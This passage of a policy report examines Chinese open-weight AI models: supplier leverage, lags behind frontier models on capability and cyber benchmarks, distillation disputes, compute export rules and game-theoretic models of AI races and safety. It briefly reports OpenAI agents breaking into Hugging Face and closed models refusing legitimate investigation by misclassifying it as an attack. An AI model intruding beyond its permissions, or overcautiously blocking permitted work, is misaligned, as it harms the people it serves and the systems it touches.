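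Chinese developers also help their country's chipmakers. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used an unusual number format, which it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released V4 in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had the model running on their hardware the same day. If developers everywhere tuned their software to such formats, Chinese chips would become easier to sell.

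So far, adoption has given the releasing country little influence. Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that African governments' AI projects rely heavily on American cloud companies. A popular Chinese model can therefore bring business to Nvidia and Amazon. China is also short of advanced chips, which limits how many it can export.

Malaysia's experience shows another limit. In 2025 the government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The chips were the sensitive part. The United States can do much less about a model download than about a shipment of servers.

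Wide use also strengthens the industry that makes the models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. China would benefit from this cycle even if it gained no influence over foreign governments.

### Technical standards

Countries with successful technology companies often shape the rules others follow. China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, and WAICO gives Beijing a place to promote them. Developers who already use Qwen or DeepSeek might accept Chinese rules more readily than unfamiliar ones.

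However, standards matter less for language models than for telephones. A phone must follow the same technical standard as the network it connects to, so companies that own patents essential to 5G can charge everyone who makes 5G equipment. Qwen and Llama models do not need to connect to each other. Where developers do need a common format, they have often adopted an American one. DeepSeek's API, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which makes it equally easy for customers to switch to DeepSeek or away from it.

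### Three ways for a ministry to get a chatbot

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about clinics and benefits. It could buy foreign chips and run a model on them, subscribe to a foreign company's hosted service, or download a foreign model's weights and run them on servers it already owns. The supplier would have very different powers in each case.

| What the ministry imports | When | What the supplier can cut off | What it can read | What it can change |
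|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Tomorrow | Repairs, updates and deliveries | Nothing, unless it has remote access | Only what the ministry installs as an update |
| Chips | In eighteen months | Replacements, extra capacity and support for newer models | The same | The same |
| Hosted service | Tomorrow | Everything | Every question and answer, unless technical safeguards prevent it | Answers, filters and prices |
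| Hosted service | In eighteen months | Everything, including the version the ministry prefers | The same, plus any records it has kept | The same, plus the model itself |
| Weights | Tomorrow | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weights | In eighteen months | The next version | Nothing | The next version's content and licence |

Chips keep working after a dispute, so the supplier's leverage grows only as the ministry needs more chips or existing ones fail. Remote access for maintenance would give the supplier more leverage, and the ministry should check whether the supplier will have such access before signing.

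The hosted service is by far the most exposed. The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models showed how quickly a service can disappear. A supplier can also refuse legitimate work without government involvement. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. The staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

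A ministry that downloads a model's weights keeps them, including any slant or backdoor they contain. If it runs them on a rented cloud, the cloud company gains most of the powers that a hosted service's provider would have, whatever country the model comes from.

How much the ministry would suffer without a new version depends on what it uses the model for. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, solved 25 per cent of the problems in CAISI's run of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. V4 Pro, released fifteen months later, solved 74 per cent. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two tests, but a programming team stuck with R1 would clearly have fallen far behind. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, R1 scored 87.5 per cent, about two points below OpenAI's much newer GPT-5. A chatbot that answers questions from the ministry's own documents could probably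 run on an old model for years.

### The comparison with Huawei

American politicians often compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the world's telephone and internet infrastructure. Seven senators cited the programme to remove Huawei equipment from American networks when they asked the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models. They feared spying, but Sharma thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei. She argues that China gained its power by becoming the supplier that countries had to go back to. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which China used a Huawei backdoor for state espionage.

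Chinese state banks lent money to Huawei's customers on terms that commercial rivals could not match. The equipment was very expensive to remove once installed. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to replace Chinese equipment in rural American networks, then had to find another $3 billion, and the work remains unfinished after six years.

Sharma uses Ethiopia as an example of a customer that lost bargaining power. In 2006 it accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit for a national network built by ZTE, Huawei's state-controlled competitor. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition, and it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some leverage. Because both companies were Chinese, the split improved Ethiopia's position with each company more than with China.

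Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weights, which users can copy, keep and run without the supplier. She thinks it holds for everything around them, because Beijing is offering many of the same countries chips, cloud services, training and finance. She describes today's dependence as shallow, because a ministry can still switch to an American model next quarter. It would deepen if engineers, tools and fine-tuned models accumulated around Chinese model families faster than users could move them.

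Developers do not seem to be locked in yet, since their favourite base model has changed twice within about two years, faster than a telephone company could replace its masts. Semafor's reporter objects more broadly that the popularity of Chinese models does not mean China can turn it into anything dangerous. Huawei's history partly supports this. Its position allowed it to propose a new architecture for the internet at the UN's telecommunications agency, but did not ensure that other countries would agree to it.

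### Weaponized interdependence

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain when states can use economic links to coerce others. Networks such as international finance tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone must use. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. It can then watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

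SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is their best-known example of both collecting information from a network and cutting others off from it. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to receive money for its oil.

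Every request to a hosted AI service passes through the company's computers, so the company's government can gain influence over foreign users by ordering it to hand over their data or block their access. Downloadable weights don't give the government this kind of influence. Once a ministry has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines, where the supplier's government can't see its questions or cut off its access.

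People download open model weights through hubs, and the most important one, Hugging Face, is American. The United States therefore has more legal power over the distribution of Chinese weights than China does. That power is limited, because people can get the same files from Alibaba's ModelScope or from anyone who has a copy.

### Can control over future versions supply the missing leverage?

China might still have leverage through the model versions that its companies have yet to publish. The export rules it proposed in October 2026 would give it legal authority to block releases, and companies are already adjusting what they offer. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen without weights in November, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest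 models. Foreign users had no say in these decisions. However, the changes do not appear to have been aimed at any particular country, and weaker hacking tools may be welcome abroad.

A threat to withhold new models works only if users also lack a good substitute. A programming company has much to lose from falling a year behind, but it could switch to an open-weight model from Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral. Switching from Qwen to DeepSeek would not protect it, because Beijing has authority over both developers. The threat would therefore be strongest if Chinese models were well ahead of all other open models and Beijing blocked every new Chinese release at once.

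When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so Beijing cannot withhold the model from Malaysia over a dispute in the South China Sea while leaving it available to Indonesia. It could only block the release worldwide, which would anger friendly countries and lose Chinese companies customers.

Technical help is easier to target than open models. Huawei has promised training for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Sharma. A ministry with few engineers may depend on the supplier's staff more than on any model, and China could withdraw those staff from one country and leave them in another. American companies run similar training programmes, so this kind of dependence is not unique to China or to open models.

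Beijing could also stop publishing the weights of the best Chinese models and supply them privately to countries it favours, perhaps through WAICO. Its draft rules already require a licence for private transfers of the largest models, so officials could decide case by case. That would give China leverage over countries that needed the newest version. But those countries would then rely on a closed supplier, which many of them chose Chinese open-weight models to avoid.

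## Does open release speed up AI development?

Open release helps companies behind the frontier catch up, and it gets cheap AI to users sooner. It is much harder to show whether it makes the leading companies move faster, because they also compete with each other and a rival can copy a good deal from a closed model.

### How open release could speed up development

Open release can speed up AI development most directly by spreading methods. Companies that publish weights often also publish papers on how they built the model, and others reuse the ideas. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, a design DeepSeek developed to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that large laboratories still read the academic literature, so an open developer's discoveries also help the richer companies it is trying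 to catch up with.

But methods also spread from closed models, in large part because a release shows other laboratories that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Several other laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with far less compute.

Newcomers can also start from a published model. DeepSeek showed this when it trained Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent, against 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent. A newcomer can get close to the published model this way but needs to add work of its own to surpass it.

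Free models also push prices down, so more people can afford to build with AI. And they shorten the leading company's head start, because it can charge a premium only until a free model of similar quality appears. That gives the company a reason to have its next model ready by then.

The same short head start could instead discourage investment. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $200 million a month until a free equivalent appears, and nothing afterwards. A seven-month head start would bring in $1.4 billion, for a profit of $400 million, while a four-month head start would bring in only $800 million, for a loss of $200 million. If investors expect a loss, they may not fund the model. Quick copying therefore makes a leader hurry only while it expects each new model to earn back its cost.

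### Bostrom's analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the first full academic treatment of these effects. People in the field were already debating them. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) traces a year of debate that included the announcement of OpenAI, and notes that many people feared closed development would concentrate power.

Bostrom used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He was not writing about model weights, so his argument applies only partly to a company that releases a model's weights but withholds its data and training code.

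He expected openness to spread existing techniques faster in the short run, because software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy. He thought the effect would be good for society but small, since so much was already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, he found the effect on speed unclear. He drew on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that firms innovate partly because they hope for a temporary monopoly. If openness removes the monopoly, research spending may fall. But Bostrom also listed incentives that would survive:

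- A firm that does original research keeps the skills it needs to understand other people's.
- Copying takes time, so the inventor of an idea still has a period alone with it.
- A firm can still gain in two ways familiar from Chinese developers: it can sell related services, and it can attract researchers who want to publish.

Bostrom also distinguished between a company that chooses to be open and a law or norm that pushes every company to be. He thought a company's own choice would probably speed up progress, especially in theory or methods, while a general rule could speed it up or slow it down. Chinese open release is mostly the companies' own choice, which is the case he thought more likely to speed up progress. But a free Qwen or Kimi also competes directly with products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and he was less confident about the effect of that kind of openness.

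He thought speed mattered less in the long run than how close the race would be. If everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are compute and data, so more developers end up near the frontier. He imagined a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If rivals were close behind, it might lose its lead by doing that work. It would also find it hard to adopt any safety measure that made the system slower or less capable.

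Bostrom also saw benefits in openness, because outsiders can spot dangers that insiders miss and a small group is less likely to monopolise advanced AI. He thought early openness might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway before the final stage. He called all these conclusions tentative.

### How long is the lag?

The head start is the easiest part of this argument to measure. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it measured the lag back to the most recent date when no model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

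That test sets a low bar for open models. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

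*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured cyber skills with two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months before it.

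The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In similar internal tests through most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

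| Measurement | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Capabilities index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

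AISI's results suggest that open models were catching up in cyber skills by mid-2026, but this may not have lasted. AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, which would be consistent with the gap widening again, although Epoch AI used a different test.

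Open models lagged much further behind closed ones in the early years. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. The open model DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

A lag of four to seven months is about as long as the extra safety work in Bostrom's example, but the leader's closest rivals are companies that keep their best models closed. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If OpenAI had stopped for a few months, Google or Anthropic would probably have overtaken it first.

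The lag between leaders and followers also doesn't measure how fast either is moving. It would stay at four months whether open release had sped up both equally or affected neither. To learn whether leaders speed up, we have to look at what they did when a strong open model appeared.

### After DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1, which is speculative, is 4 × 10^25.

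The best evidence that R1 made a leading laboratory hurry is a post on X by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on 27 January that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The release dates are less informative. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but when it announced the o3 models on 20 December, a month before R1, it had already said that o3-mini would be ready around the end of January. It released the full o3 on 16 April. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, but it must have been well into developing the model before R1 appeared. R1 may have moved some of OpenAI's launches forward by days or weeks, but outsiders cannot tell which ones.

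Prices fell, though not only because of R1. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent and said it had found a more efficient way to run the model. Competition may have made OpenAI more willing to pass on the saving, but that competition came from Google as well as from R1.

Spending did not fall after R1 came out, contrary to the argument that open release discourages investment. The day after the release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. A plan of that size must have been in preparation before R1, so it was not a response to it. Fifteen months later, Epoch AI described the American data-centre boom as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Investors might have spent even more without R1, but any such effect was too small to see.

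R1's clearest effect was to make other developers more open. Several Chinese laboratories, including Baidu, followed DeepSeek in publishing their weights, and OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

R1 may have mattered more as a warning than as a product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, since dozens of Chinese local governments adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks. But if R1 took few paying customers from OpenAI, Altman was reacting to what DeepSeek might do next.

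### After Kimi K3

*As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that the launch of K3 in mid-July 2026 contributed to a sharp sell-off in American and South Korean chip shares. The sell-off reflects investors' fears and does not show how the laboratories responded.

Release dates are even weaker evidence of K3's effect than of R1's, because American companies were already releasing models so often. OpenAI put out a new model every four to eight weeks from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so some American release was bound to follow K3 within a month or two. To attribute one to K3, we would need evidence that a company changed its plans, such as Altman's post about R1. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him, which does not fit the claim that K3 made everyone speed up.

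The effect on prices is also hard to attribute to K3. Companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In the week of its launch, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, and none came from Moonshot.

AISI's cyber tests show how large the price difference had become by then. It compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices:

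| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

Anthropic had not tried to match the price of DeepSeek's model, which did the same work for about a forty-fifth as much. It did not need to while customers would pay for the best model. Axios notes that most corporate work does not require the smartest model, so cheap models take the routine jobs first. The leaders keep the demanding jobs and have a strong reason to stay ahead on them. This has paid well so far, with Cloutier and colleagues putting Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. But they also think K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought in that money, so the leaders may not be protected from cheaper models for long.

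### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models. If they are right, much of these developers' speed comes from access to closed models.

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September it said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract the model reasoning it hides from users. It linked part of that activity to people associated with Moonshot, VOA reports. The Trump administration made its own accusation against Moonshot in July, the week before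 the company published K3's weights.

Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that they came from original changes to the model's architecture. GZERO Media reported that several AI researchers also doubted the administration's accusation.

Epoch AI's essay, written before K3, gives some technical reasons for doubt. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of problem. A developer that distills another model, by training on its answers, still needs the computers and software for that stage. Distilled models also tend to do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere.

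The essay estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) can still cut the compute a developer needs several times over. But it says this probably could not make up for a tenfold shortage. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. Exchanges vary enormously in length, but if the 200 million that Anthropic alleges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 200 billion tokens. Even shared among several companies, that would be plenty for the later stages of training.

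Some evidence comes from outside the companies. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. This supports the claim that the practice is common, but not the claim that it produced K3.

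K3's uneven abilities may be another sign of distillation. UK AISI and CAISI found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may be the reason. This would make sense if American models refuse to write attacks, leaving few answers to copy. But a company with less compute or less interest in hacking would end up with the same weakness.

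Both sides could be partly right, since a new architecture could make K3 efficient to train while copied answers improved its performance on particular tasks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can see the full records of who used their models, and both compete with the companies they accuse. An open-weight release does not normally include the training data that could settle the question.

Distillation also limits how much anyone can blame on open release, because it works on closed models too. The copying would continue even if every company kept its weights private. Open release matters afterward, because when Moonshot publishes K3, everyone else gets whatever the model learned, from whatever source.

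### Do followers depend on foreign compute or on copying?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder, and on 19 November a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Until then, a company in Beijing could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any.

The rule requires a licence before certain overseas data centres can provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. GSMinfo puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Some data centres that already served Chinese customers have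 until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case.

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai and Moonshot faced delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter said it was late partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, so Kimi K4 would be due in January 2027. Internally, Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and one person estimated that K4 could be delayed to mid-2027.

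Only Z.ai's missed date had already happened, and the rule can hardly have caused it, because it had been in force for only days and existing suppliers could still have been running. If the source is right, the delay is evidence that Z.ai's pace depends partly on copying. But the delay may have other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai released on 23 November, so training may have taken longer than planned. It would also be large enough to fall under China's proposed export rules, which could complicate publishing its weights. And people at a Chinese company may find it easier to blame American restrictions than their own mistakes.

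The delay forecast for Moonshot assumes it loses all its foreign compute, which had not happened. Still, the company behaves as if it needs that compute. It rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. A person with knowledge of its operations said the computing available in China could not fill the gap.

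An earlier case supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Officials had encouraged the company to use those chips. Copying answers from American models could not have fixed this hardware problem.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that safeguards against distillation and limits on compute affect different stages of training. The safeguards should soon affect the smaller updates between major releases, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine an existing model. Compute limits should affect flagships, which need very large training runs from the start. Z.ai's experience does not quite fit this, because it released the smaller update but not the flagship, and its source partly blamed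 the safeguards.

The rule should provide a better test after 17 February, because Chinese companies depend on foreign data centres to different degrees. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than other developers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down and the other two do not, they probably lacked foreign compute. If Zhipu slows down as much as Moonshot, the loss of American models' answers becomes a more likely explanation, unless Huawei's chips fail again.

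## What do models of races predict about safety?

Most formal models of technology races predict that developers take less care when they have more rivals and when the leader is only slightly ahead. Open release tends to add rivals and shorten leads, so these models suggest that it makes AI development more dangerous. Some models suggest the opposite. For example, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that AI companies would slow down if they all published their findings immediately. Nearly all of these results depend on the assumption that making AI safer slows its development.

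### A race between teams that know each other's strength

Bostrom's worry about a developer that skips safety work because rivals are close behind has an earlier, mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

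score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

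Suppose every team knows all the capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by D. If D is smaller than e, the leader's safety is D/e. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the intermediate steps, which are short:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing safety just below s − D.
2. By overtaking, the runner-up gets a payoff of almost s − D, the probability that its own AI succeeds.
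3. By staying behind, it gets s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking therefore pays if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses

s = D / e

If D is at least as large as e, the leader can afford total safety.

If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would overtake, because it would expect nearly 0.4 from doing so and only 0.3 from staying behind. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

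D is a difference in capability, not time, so we can't put the measured lag of four to seven months into this formula. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies and discoveries. But under the formula, if sharing halves the lead, it must also halve the enmity to leave safety unchanged. Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3 does not seem to have had that effect in Washington, where officials were accusing the company of copying American models.

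### More teams and more information

In the model, capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so each extra team makes a close finish more likely. When μ is smaller than e, the overall probability of disaster is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for some sample values:

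| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 84% | 89% | 87% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

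When enmity and μ are both low, as in the first two rows of the table, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge it later in the paper. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013, researchers had little idea how hard advanced AI would be to build or which route would work, whereas companies now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks.

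The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the state's lead in performance and on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

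With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m, which measures how decisive the race is, is 1 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

The decisiveness of a race also determines whether information about rivals' positions improves safety. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. As an example of that effect, they cite Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

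The commercial race in AI does not look very decisive so far, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been nearly level and none has driven the others out of business. A race to build AI that gives one state lasting military superiority could be much more decisive, and the same information would do more harm in that race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions while everyone benefits from them. This version is closer to how AI companies compete, since a model can cause an accident without being the best in the world.

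### When does racing do harm, and when does regulation?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies races in which taking risks can be the right choice. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. Teams earn a benefit in each round and compete for a much larger prize at the end. Safe teams spend resources on precautions. Unsafe teams skip them and move v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

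If the prize is large and near, the earnings from each round hardly matter. If every team is unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast as safe teams would and keep it with probability 1 − p. As a group, they do better than if they were all safe when v(1 − p) is more than 1, which is the same as p being below 1 − 1/v.

Each team's choice depends on what it can expect to win. A safe team shares the prize with a safe rival and gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids a setback takes the whole prize from a safe rival and shares it with an unsafe one. If the two kinds of rival are equally common, that unsafe team wins three times as much as a safe team, and wins it v times as fast. If p is the chance of a setback, safe behaviour spreads only when 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p must be greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

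For teams that gain 50 per cent in speed by ignoring safety (v = 1.5), the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent:

| Probability of a setback | What teams come to do | What is best for the teams | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignore safety | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Take precautions | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions | None |

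When the prize is far away, teams care more about keeping their earnings from each round and usually take precautions without being forced to. If setbacks are rare, they may even take more precautions than is good for them, and Han and colleagues would then encourage them to take risks.

Han and colleagues' case against regulation is weaker than it looks, because their model includes only the teams' gains and losses. In the main version, a setback hurts only the team that caused it. The results are the same when the other teams share the damage, but the model still leaves out people outside the race. A developer could find a 20 per cent chance of an accident worth taking even if it was unacceptable to everyone else.

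If free, openly released models took away most of the income from today's products, a company would have less to lose from a setback and more reason to gamble on winning the race. This hasn't happened to the leading companies yet. Anthropic's revenue, for example, kept growing while Chinese models spread.

### Races between hostile states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both sides.

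A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, so it waits. A state that wouldn't much mind losing also waits. In both cases, the danger rises when the follower catches up. But a follower that is only a little behind and hates losing will gamble on an AI system it does not understand. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is just far enough behind to be tempted by a short cut. If this follower catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the danger falls.

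Armstrong and colleagues' formula excludes this gamble because the leader knows exactly how much safety to give up to make overtaking unprofitable. A real government would be less certain about its rival.

China's AI developers resemble the frustrated follower in some ways. They are only months behind, and export controls keep them short of chips. If China's government were hostile enough to gamble, helping its developers catch up would make the race safer. But nobody has measured hostility on the model's scale, and the model is about states gambling for a decisive military or political advantage, not companies selling cheap AI for coding.

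Stafford and colleagues also warn that safety research can backfire. If a powerful version becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have waited or chosen a weaker version may now use it, which they call risk compensation. Past a certain point, further improvements always reduce the total risk, and that point comes sooner between hostile states. Small improvements are most likely to backfire between states on fairly good terms, because those states would otherwise have been cautious.

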